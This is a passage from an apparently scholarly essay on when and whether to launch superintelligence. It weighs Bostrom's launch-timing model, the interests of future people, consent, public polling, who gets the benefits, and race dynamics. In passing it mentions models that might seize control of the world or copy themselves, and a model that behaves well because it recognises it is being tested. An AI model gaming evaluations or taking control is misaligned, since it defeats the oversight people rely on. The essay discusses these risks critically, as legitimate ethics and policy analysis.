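In the running example, this argument makes the best launch date much later. If a year is about a billionth of humanity's possible future, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year lowers the risk by more than one in a billion. That would mean waiting about 170 years, until the risk was around one in 100 million, and nobody alive today would see the launch.

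Other dangers would shorten the best wait. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, would wipe out humanity, and a superintelligence would remove that danger, the best wait would be about 38 years, with a launch risk of 0.9%. That wait is still four times as long as the best one for people now alive.

### Barnett's objections

The most original objection to this reasoning from Barnett, who advocates acceleration, is that it fits an asteroid much better than it fits AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave the planet empty, but an AI that did so would still exist and could settle the stars. On his view, the loss would be the eight billion people now alive, which is terrible but can be weighed against the billions of lives that AI medicine might save. He suspects that people who see more at stake are attached to the human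 species for its own sake, and he compares replacement by AI to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next.

Utilitarians who say that all well-being counts equally, whoever has it, need to explain why a civilisation of AIs would be worth less than one of humans. Some commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum simply accepted that they prefer human civilisation. Others replied that AIs would probably not care about the same things as people. Barnett answered that there is little evidence about what an AI civilisation would be like, so it could turn out better or worse than ours, and we should suspend judgment.

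But suspending judgment favours keeping people alive. If humans survive, they can still create conscious, flourishing AIs once they know more. If an AI kills everyone and turns out to feel nothing, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

Barnett argues that nobody can predict effects over billions of years. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do in 20 years, he notes, and hardly anyone would support a ruinous war for its benefits over the next billion years. This is a good reason to ignore most claims about the far future, but extinction is an unusual case. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that a country whose people are all dead has no future to predict. Barnett can still ask whether a delay would prevent extinction or merely postpone it, and people who favor caution need to answer that.

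Barnett's third complaint is that if 10²³ future people each have significant moral weight, the eight billion people now living count for almost nothing. He calls this "a ghastly moral stance". The 170-year wait illustrates his point, because everyone now alive would die of something else before it ended. But one can share his reaction and still give future people some weight.

Finally, Barnett doubts that delay makes technology safer. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. Wide use of weaker AI systems could likewise teach developers a great deal, but a launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn from it. Barnett also overstates the death toll of a ten-year delay, which he puts at nearly a billion. At today's rate about 620 million people would die in that time, and AI could not save all of them.

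### Do living people care only about the living?

The longest argument in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper was about his choice to count only existing people. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit also complained that in Bostrom's surgery comparison, a planner effectively chooses the date of the operation by adding up years, without regard to the patient's wishes.

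Habryka went further and called the approach "deeply sociopathic", comparing it to advice for someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The arithmetic partly supports Habryka. If people in 1700 could have taken a gamble with a 10% chance of giving everyone then alive 1,400 more years and a 90% chance of killing them all, they should have accepted, counting only their own expected years. Probably none of us would then have been born. But they would have refused odds worse than about one in 35, so the chance could not have been as slim as Habryka implies. A strict defender of the person-affecting view can reply that people who never exist don't miss anything, but few people are likely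 to find that satisfying.

Bostrom doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his overall position. He described it as one voice in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where different moral theories have seats. He also argued that governments behave more as if they served only their present citizens than all possible future people. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people now alive, and they leave debts to later generations.

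Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He was confident that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive still lived out a happy life. That seems right, and it weakens Bostrom's appeal to how governments behave, since a government can neglect the distant future and still want humanity to survive.

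Another commenter defended person-affecting views against the charge of selfishness. Some people who devote much of their lives to helping others hold such views, because they think it better to relieve the suffering of people who exist than to create new happy people. The commenter also noted that a person-affecting view can take account of what living people want, including their wish for humanity to survive, which Bostrom's calculations leave out.

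Barnett replied to Habryka that including people's concern for future generations would make little difference, because most people care chiefly about themselves and their families. As evidence, he cited falling birth rates, rising carbon emissions and a survey in which most people did not find extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 257 British people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of the world's population and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order. Those who did were then asked which was the bigger step, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to extinction. Only 23% chose the second. Barnett reports this basic result correctly, but the survey's full results are more complicated.

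Other participants got slightly different versions of the question. Some had to consider the long-term consequences, and others learned that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. Some read about a catastrophe that made people sterile without killing them, which is close to Habryka's example.

| Version of the question | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
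|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very good future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues warned that the unprompted answers might not reflect people's considered views. They concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future until someone mentions it. The last row is closest to the choice that worries Habryka, since supporters of AI expect a very good future if the launch succeeds.

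*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about 70% of both American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first two count against Barnett's claim that concern for the future adds little, while the third reflects concern for people alive at the time.

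But the Americans ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to reach 30% before prevention should come first. That supports Barnett's view that most people don't share the longtermist belief that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. Neither team asked people whether they would give up a longer life for a lower risk of extinction, so both sides are guessing at the answer.

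People who give future generations some weight would still wait much longer than they would in Bostrom's model. The reader who recalculated his waiting times assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect about 1,000 years of life. The table applies the same method to the example with a 50% risk.

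| Weight given to future people | Wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Worth a tenth of living people's expected years | About 20 years | 6% |
| Worth half of those years | About 47 years | 0.3% |
| Full weight, as in *Astronomical Waste* | About 170 years | One in 100 million |

Giving up a tenth removes about two thirds of the risk, because life expectancy falls slowly once the best date has passed. So moderate concern for the future is enough to justify a much later launch, without anyone having to accept the 170-year wait.

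### Caution without fair shares

Counting future people makes the case against racing much stronger. Suppose a race brings the launch forward by a year and adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction. In Bostrom's simple model, people now alive would gain from this even at a 50% risk, because one in 40 of them would otherwise die during the extra year. If future people count fully, the loss from the extra risk is about ten million times the gain from launching a year earlier.

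But this argument applies as strongly to a launch that would benefit everybody as to one that would benefit a few. After a successful launch, denying half of today's population the treatment and leaving them to die at 60 would hardly affect a total that included trillions of descendants. Objectors who appeal to future people therefore gain a powerful reason for caution, but from a theory that gives almost no weight to their complaint about unequal access.

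Fairness between generations may favour developing AI faster. Someone who dies at 70 during a long delay is much worse off than descendants who live for centuries, so a prioritarian, who gives extra weight to the worse off, has reason to put the living person first. That reasoning is straightforward only if the descendants will exist either way, because priority for the worse off doesn't settle how much it matters if they never exist.

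Concern for future people is a weak argument for never building superintelligence. If superintelligence could protect humanity from other dangers or help people settle other stars, a permanent ban might also leave future generations much worse off. Someone who wants a ban for their sake has to believe that humanity could last as long and do as well without superintelligence.

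## May the risk be imposed on people who have not agreed to it?

Concern for future people is a powerful reason for caution, but unlike lack of consent, it gives nobody now alive a complaint of their own. A patient can object to an operation that a surgeon performed without asking, even if it went well. People might object in the same way to a launch of transformative AI that they had not agreed to, even if it raised their life expectancy.

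### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) develops the objection from a story about a taxi. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and the driver reaches a canal bridge that has begun to lift for a ship. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but would carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The driver asks whether to try it, and you say no.

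He compares this with Sam Altman's decision whether to release a new OpenAI model that might be able and willing to seize control of the world. You know the chance of a crash in the taxi, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely the model is to seize control. The model might do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might also kill eight billion people, whereas a taxi crash might kill four people. The driver also asks permission, while Altman has asked few or none of those eight billion people. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

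The driver analogy is less clearly right about the size of the benefit. By agreeing to the jump, a passenger with 40 years left to live would lose about five months of life expectancy to save five minutes, so anyone would refuse. Bostrom's comparison with surgery suggests a different journey, in which every passenger is dying and a hospital across the canal could give them centuries more life. Many would then tell the driver to jump. But the driver would still have to ask, and a passenger the hospital had refused to admit would have no reason to agree. Others might want to reach the hospital but prefer to wait for the bridge to come down, like people who want superintelligence but oppose a race.

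The closest precedent comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this possibility and found it very unlikely, though they called further work "highly desirable" in their report. The project tested the bomb in July 1945 anyway, and the rest of the world had no say. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources but that the risks needed further research, and it released the model.

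### How much risk, and how many times?

Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. Crossing a street might conceivably start a chain of events that ends in a world war, and nobody stays home for that reason. But even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls a lot of corpses for a single product. He is wary of relying on this calculation because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange conclusions in other cases.

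The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might help with other dangers that threaten humanity. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a system.

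He also warns against applying such a limit to one release at a time. If a 2% risk of extinction is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If each release carried a separate 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th release. Keeping the total risk across 35 releases within 2% would limit each to about 0.06%. In a race, each company assesses its own product, and nobody is responsible for the total risk.

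Adding up the risks from each launch may overstate the total. The risks may not be independent, since a flaw that many systems share would probably appear early or not at all. A safe superintelligence might also protect people from dangerous ones that came later, but it wouldn't help with the launches before it.

Aaronson's 2% is the risk he would accept for himself. His neighbour's limit might be zero, but a single launch exposes them both, and arithmetic can't settle whether the neighbour may be put at risk without agreeing to it.

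### Who would have to agree?

In medicine, a doctor explains the risks of a treatment and the patient may refuse it. Häggström considers whether the same rule could apply to AI, and finds the best comparison in work on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which would also affect everyone. He credits the main difficulty to the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A veto for each person would stop any project that affects many people, including most of the projects that made the world richer. But without a veto people can't opt out, and Hansson thinks it is then wrong to call the procedure informed consent.

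Consent must also be informed, which is difficult when the risk is so uncertain. Companies test new models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet. A clever model might also behave well because it recognises the test, and the staff who test it are already exposed to it. Experts' estimates of the risk range from almost nothing to near certainty. A surgeon who could say only that an operation kills between 0.01% and 99% of patients would have trouble getting informed consent.

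Häggström concludes that the medical rule doesn't fit, but that companies still need democratic consent from the public. He thinks people should have a say regardless of the risk of extinction, because even a successful superintelligence would upset every part of the labour market and transform society. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

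In 2026 Häggström applied this to Bostrom's paper. He wrote that unanimous consent would still be too much to ask, but that it is reasonable to require the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before the most momentous action in history. Bostrom's silence on consent suggested to him "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Bostrom had already answered a similar complaint from Kulveit about the surgery comparison. He replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still study the options to help the patient choose. Likewise, one can work out how different launch dates would affect people without saying who should pick the date. He added that the real decision will probably come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so the practical question is how people might influence it.

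The reply is partly right. Publishing survival rates for an operation doesn't force anyone to have it, and voters would need something like Bostrom's calculations to vote sensibly. But he then sums up his findings as advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", that only a few companies and governments can follow. They need to know whether they may act before anyone else has agreed.

### Risks that people may impose without asking

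People impose small risks on each other all the time without asking, so the objection needs some account of when that is permissible. Nozick, who argued that individuals have rights nobody may violate for the general good, recognised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. A rule against killing your neighbour doesn't settle whether you may do something with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing them, and forbidding all such acts would rule out driving a car. Nozick found no principled way, within a theory of rights, to say how small a chance is small enough.

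One answer is to allow people to impose risks on others if they compensate the victims. Nozick saw two problems with this as a general rule. People would live in fear of some harms even if they expected compensation. And if victims get only enough to make up for their loss, whoever imposed the risk keeps all the profit, whereas the victims could have bargained for a share if they had been asked first.

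No one can be compensated after extinction, so any payment would have to come beforehand, for the risk itself. By the American valuation of life that Jones uses, a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. A company whose launch carried a 5% risk would then owe each American about $500,000, or some $170 trillion in total, more than five times the country's yearly output. People who expected to get the treatment might consider it sufficient payment, but those who would never get it would still be owed the money.

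Hansson's 2003 paper *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* offers a way to allow ordinary risks without everyone's consent. He starts from the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, though other considerations can override it. He considers it acceptable to expose someone to a risk only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but each is better off than if nobody drove.

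In the exclusive version of the two-group case, the launch fails this test at any level of risk, because the people due to die at 60 can only lose. The centuries of life the other group would gain don't change this, because Hansson's condition applies to each exposed person separately.

Partial access makes the answer less clear. If the group due to die at 60 had a 10% chance of treatment, a launch would raise its members' life expectancy at any risk below about 82%, and in that sense work to their advantage. But a successful launch would give them 137 extra years on average and the other group 1,350, though both would run the same risk of dying. Hansson also requires the system to be fair, which is hard to say of this one. Drivers take and impose similar risks, but here a handful of companies would impose the risk on people who only bear it, such as a farmer in Malawi.

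A defender of the launch could define the system more broadly, to include the research elsewhere that produced the vaccines and antibiotics the farmer has already benefited from. Superintelligence is perhaps one more product of that system. But the farmer will keep those benefits whether or not anyone launches a superintelligence. If past benefits could justify any new risk, a country that had once supplied vaccines would be justified in testing nuclear weapons upwind of the people it had vaccinated. So any activity that imposes a large new risk should also have to benefit the people exposed to it.

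Racing can fail the condition even if everyone gets the treatment. Suppose two firms skip six months of safety tests, and the launch then carries a 20% risk. In Bostrom's simple model, a person of average life expectancy gains from the earlier date only if skipping the tests added less than about one percentage point to the risk. A healthy 20-year-old, who loses almost nothing by waiting, gains only if the tests would not have reduced the risk. Someone with two years left to live would gain even if the tests would have removed the entire 20% risk. No date can work to everyone's advantage, so a fair system would need some way to settle the conflict, but in a race between two firms the date is set by accident.

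### Would people agree if they thought it through?

When nobody can ask everyone, it may be enough that people would agree if asked, but in the exclusive version, where only one group gets access, no risk, however small, would be acceptable to both groups if they counted only expected years of life. The group with access would accept a risk of up to about 96%, and the group without access would accept none.

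Harsanyi's chooser, who doesn't know which group they will be in, would accept a risk of up to 94%. But real people do know, at least roughly. People in rich countries can guess that they will be among the first to benefit, and it would be odd to hold poor people to a bargain they might have made if they hadn't known they were poor.

Even in the shared version, hypothetical consent is a weak substitute for actual consent. An emergency doctor may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would probably agree, but the doctor relies on this guess only because the patient can't answer. If the patient is awake, the doctor has to ask. Most of the eight billion people at risk are like the awake patient, able to give an opinion.

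The risk people would accept might be very different from the one Bostrom's formula calculates for them. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would not answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. Bostrom's allowance for discounting and caution lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to 61%, but it covers only how people value the length and quality of their own lives.

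In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that many people's deepest worry about AI is losing control and purpose, which a cure for cancer doesn't address. She notes that technology leaders have nonetheless settled on cures as their best answer to public hostility. She cites an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in which 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. Someone could reasonably prefer living to 85 in a world that still needed them to living for centuries in one that didn't.

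In a footnote, Bostrom remarks that people may misunderstand their own rational interests, or shade what they say to fit social norms. Some surely do. Häggström calls it paternalism to press ahead on that basis, at least when doing so carries a 95% chance that everyone dies. Medical ethics mostly supports his view, since a competent adult may refuse an operation even for bad reasons. But a patient who refuses surgery doesn't stop other patients from having it, while people who refuse an AI launch do stop others from getting its benefits, so their refusal can't have quite the same authority.

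That is why Häggström asks for a majority instead of a veto, but a majority doesn't protect the people whom unequal access harms. Suppose 60% of people were sure to get the treatment and 40% were sure not to, and everyone voted according to their own expected years. The launch would win the vote even if it had a 90% chance of killing everyone. A two-thirds rule would block it, but not if only 30% were excluded. Children, who make up roughly 30% of humanity and have the most years to lose, would normally have no vote. So a majority vote would help the excluded only if they were numerous or if enough other voters cared about them. An objector who worries about access needs Hansson's condition as well as Häggström's vote.

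### The dying have not agreed to wait

Advocates of speed can make the same objection to delay. People now dying of cancer never agreed to wait, and if they miss a cure because of a delay, others have imposed that loss on them. On this view, both choices affect people who haven't consented, so the lack of consent is not a reason to prefer either one.

The usual answer is that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. The philosopher Philippa Foot illustrated the difference with two rescues. In the first, people in a jeep can save five others from a rising tide only by leaving behind one person who needs help elsewhere. In the second, the one person is trapped on the narrow road to the five, and the jeep can reach them only by driving over him. Most people think the rescuers may leave him behind but may not run him over, although he dies and the five live in both cases.

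A company that launches a superintelligence that kills everyone has killed them, even if it meant well, just as a factory owner has if a leak from the factory kills people. A company that delays its launch for another year of testing has failed to save some people it might have saved. Launching is like driving a jeep to a rescue along a road where a man is in the way. In an exclusive launch, people who can never get the treatment are in that man's position. In a shared launch, the people on the road are also waiting for rescue, and some of them would let the jeep continue. The distinction between killing and failing to save therefore matters most when access to the treatment is most limited.

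Some philosophers reject the distinction between killing and letting die. James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. One drowns the boy in the bath. The other goes in meaning to do the same, finds that the boy has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels saw no moral difference between them. But the men may seem equally bad because both want the boy dead, whereas people who would delay AI for safety's sake don't want cancer patients to die.

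About 62 million people die each year, roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If a year's delay cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points, it would be expected to save more lives than it lost, even if new medicine from transformative AI could have saved everyone who died that year. Someone who also thinks killing is worse than letting die will accept a delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

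This distinction is a weaker defense for a government that bans AI, because the government would be stopping others from saving people, as well as failing to save them itself. Blocking the road to the beach is an act, and someone who blocks a clear road is responsible when the five drown. A government that banned a safe and effective cancer drug couldn't excuse itself by saying that cancer had killed the patients.

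If a jeep on its way to rescue five people on a beach is about to drive over someone, anyone may stop it, and the five have no right that it carry on. Similarly, whether a ban on launching an AI system wrongs the dying people it might save depends on how dangerous the launch would be to others. AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is about 5% for AI in general, which is high enough that a ban would not wrong the dying. If experts came to agree that a system was safe and that its medicine would reach everyone, the dying would have a strong complaint against a government that still forbade it. A temporary ban with a stated condition for ending it is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent one.

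Courts and regulators already make patients wait for experimental drugs. In 2007 an American federal appeals court ruled that terminally ill people had no constitutional right to buy such drugs before regulators approved them. Congress gave these patients a limited way to obtain unapproved drugs in 2018. They had a better case than someone who wants a company to risk everybody's life, because they wanted to risk only their own.

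People who are dying may still be owed something if AI is slowed. Nozick thought that a community that forbids an activity because it might harm others must compensate the people the ban disadvantages. If it forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, for example, it should help pay for their taxis. He was writing about people who lose the freedom to act, whereas a cancer patient under an AI ban loses a possible cure, but the idea extends naturally to the patient. A government that slows AI for everyone's safety could reasonably be expected to spend more on ordinary medical research and on faster trials.

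### What people have actually said

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Scientific agreement on safety would therefore not be enough without public support.

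The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes co-founder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

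The Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 American adults ran by text message and online panel from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Participants read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and answered questions about benefits as well as risks. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either until it is proven safe and controllable or ever. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* puts those who answered "never" at 30%, so slightly more people wanted to wait for proof than wanted a permanent ban.

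Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who chose a middle option or had no view.

Other pollsters have found similar caution. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) asked about the pace of AI. AP-NORC drew its sample at random from a standing panel, so its survey is more reliable than surveys of volunteers. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used volunteers from online panels but asked the most detailed questions about superintelligence.

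| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When to develop superhuman AI | 64% only when proven safe, or never; 5% as quickly as possible |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quick; 19% about right; 2% too slow |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% agree; 8% disagree |
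| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI | 64% too quick; about a quarter right; 8% too slow |
| Gallup | US adults | Safety rules or speed | 80% keep the rules; 9% put speed first |

The 82% probably overstates the support, because people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them. The institute's forced choices are more informative. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred compulsory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the strongest opposition, with over half of American voters in a new study opposing companies building superintelligent AI.

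The polls are good evidence that most Americans haven't consented to a race. They are much weaker evidence about whether people would consent to building superintelligence at all, since many would accept it on conditions. Answers to questions about the pace of "AI" also reflect worries about jobs, data centres and chatbots, which have little to do with extinction.

The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. This fits poorly with Bostrom's model, in which old people should be the keenest on speed. The question didn't mention cures, and many older people may not expect any to arrive in time. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that the people with most to gain from haste are asking for it.

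None of these polls included a question about trading a risk of extinction for a longer life, and no survey with a proper sample appears to have done so. Kruger's *Should we build ASI*, an informal web page, comes closest. Visitors vote on a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, medicine cures every disease, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person alive today. The visitors' votes can't stand in for the world's opinion, and a yes vote would support taking the risk only if the benefits were fully shared.

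A better survey would ask about different levels of risk, tell some people that they would get the treatment late or never, and include people outside the United States. It would also explain the issue first. The University of Maryland does this in surveys where people read briefings and the best arguments on each side, checked by experts from both, before they answer. In 2025 it surveyed 1,202 Americans this way about lethal autonomous weapons, and 74% favoured a treaty to ban them. Someone could do the same for superintelligence, and the answers would be closer to informed consent than any figure in the table.

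### Who decides now

For now, the decision rests mainly with the companies and, to a lesser extent, their governments. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that President Trump resists the slowdown that some company leaders want, because he fears it would give China an advantage. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may make a launch safer, but hiring them doesn't give the public a say in whether it happens.

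American voters could express a view in the midterm elections of November 2026, but those elections fell well short of what Häggström had in mind. When AP-NORC asked in September which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. About 96% of the people whom a failed launch would kill live outside the United States and can't vote in its elections.

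## Would a slower pace or a promise to share spread the benefits?

People who have no say in a launch would have less reason to object if they could count on getting the medicine that results. A slower pace might give governments time to arrange that, or developers might keep racing and promise to share. The access objection to racing works only if a race would bring the benefits to fewer people than an agreed pace would.

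For most people, an agreement to slow down would be worth a short wait even if it improved their chance of treatment only slightly. Suppose a race ends in a launch today with a 20% catastrophe risk and gives everyone a 50% chance of treatment, while an agreement would postpone the launch by two years at the same risk. In Bostrom's simple model, a person with 40 years left gains from the agreement if it raises their chance of treatment to 52.5%, and a person with 30 years left gains if it reaches 53.4%. For someone with two years left, even certain treatment wouldn't make up for the delay. If the agreement made access slightly worse, most people would lose by it.

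### Why a race might concentrate the benefits

Sharing the benefits of AI takes time to organise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. It describes a state that races to build AGI as avoiding rules that would slow its own developers and trying to slow its rivals. It points out that democracies need time to debate and pass laws. A race also rewards secrecy, because rivals copy published ideas, and the public can't hold developers to account for plans it can't see.

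Governments negotiated the WHO Pandemic Agreement for more than three years and still haven't settled its rules for sharing vaccines. A pause of 1.3 years, the best length in one of Bostrom's scenarios, would be too short for a treaty like that. The time needed is therefore a better reason to start work on sharing now than to pause briefly just before launch. Companies can move faster when they want to. Gilead licensed generic lenacapavir eight months before American regulators approved the drug for preventing HIV.

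A second worry is that the winner could dictate terms. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could end with a rival in front, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. A state with a decisive advantage, they add, could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy", with one state giving orders and the others obeying. They also expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests. Before a launch, the people who provide a developer's chips, electricity, money and permission can ask for something in return, but after a decisive victory the developer might no longer need them.

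Races also encourage states to keep technology from each other. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. There may be good security reasons for this, since the chips could be used in a weapons programme, but they could also be used to search for new drugs.

The two papers share two authors, and both oppose racing mainly because it makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither is a study of who gets the benefits. They describe a plausible mechanism for the access objection but don't measure it.

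### Why it might not

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. Spies can steal a finished model, rivals can train cheaper models on its answers, and a frightened state can sabotage a data centre. Catching up is also easier than leading. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only months. This is a good argument against racing because it makes the prize smaller, but it also weakens the claim that a race would let one winner keep the medicine, so opponents of racing can't easily make both arguments.

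Competition also cuts prices, as it has for AI models. A company that refused to sell a treatment to some customers would lose them to any rival that had one.

Competing to invent something first is different from competing to supply it. The price of HIV drugs fell when Cipla and other companies made copies, long after the race to discover the drugs was over. A race to superintelligence with a clear winner might leave the world with a single supplier, whereas two firms that agreed to finish their safety tests and launched in the same month would give it two. An agreed pace could therefore produce more price competition than a race. It could also produce less, because firms that meet to agree on a date might also agree on prices.

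The alternative to a race could be a single project run slowly by one government or a small group of them, but there is little historical reason to expect such a project to share. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, but in 1946 the American Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the results. A superintelligence project with a few rich members could treat everyone else the same way, and without a rival project, the excluded countries would have nobody else to buy from.

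Open release spreads benefits most reliably, because nobody can take back a model that millions of people have downloaded. But it also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say technical progress alone can't prevent misuse.

Racing probably makes exclusion from the benefits more likely if one developer can pull far ahead, but it may make exclusion less likely if several stay close together. An agreement on pace helps access only if it includes terms on access. Most proposals for slowing AI are about testing and safety, so those terms would have to be added.

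### Why danger doesn't slow the racers

Even if everyone would do better at an agreed pace, rivals may be unable to agree on one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to compare how advocates of racing see the situation with how they see it themselves. Only the order of the numbers in the tables matters.

| What two rivals do | Payoffs as advocates of racing see them | Payoffs as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see them |
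|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 5 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the middle column, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and each ends up with 2 instead of 3. In the right-hand column, each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do. That makes trust, and ways of checking that the other side is keeping its word, far more important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that talk of an inevitable race can help to start one. In 2025 they didn't think the world was in a race yet, and Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China didn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

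*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the gloomier conclusion that a larger shared catastrophe doesn't deter rivals. In its model, two rivals are ready to launch an AI that is worth V if it works. Launching costs I and carries a catastrophe risk of x. If the launch fails, each rival loses D, whoever launched. If it succeeds, the rival that came second gets a share S of the value and the winner keeps the rest.

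Launching first is worth

(1 − S) × (1 − x) × V − x × D − I

and coming second is worth

S × (1 − x) × V − x × D

Both lines contain the same loss, x × D. Subtracting the second line from the first removes it and leaves

(1 − 2S) × (1 − x) × V − I

A rival launches first whenever this is above zero, and D no longer appears.

Suppose two rivals are racing to launch an AI worth $30 billion. Launching costs $10 billion and carries a 20% risk of a catastrophe that would cost each rival $100 billion, and the loser of the race gets nothing. An 80% chance of $30 billion is worth $24 billion, so after subtracting $20 billion in expected catastrophe losses and the $10 billion launch cost, the first to launch expects to lose $6 billion. The second expects to lose $20 billion. Both therefore try to launch first, although they would lose nothing if neither launched. If the catastrophe cost each rival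 $1 trillion, the first would expect to lose $186 billion and the second $200 billion, so launching first would still be better by $14 billion.

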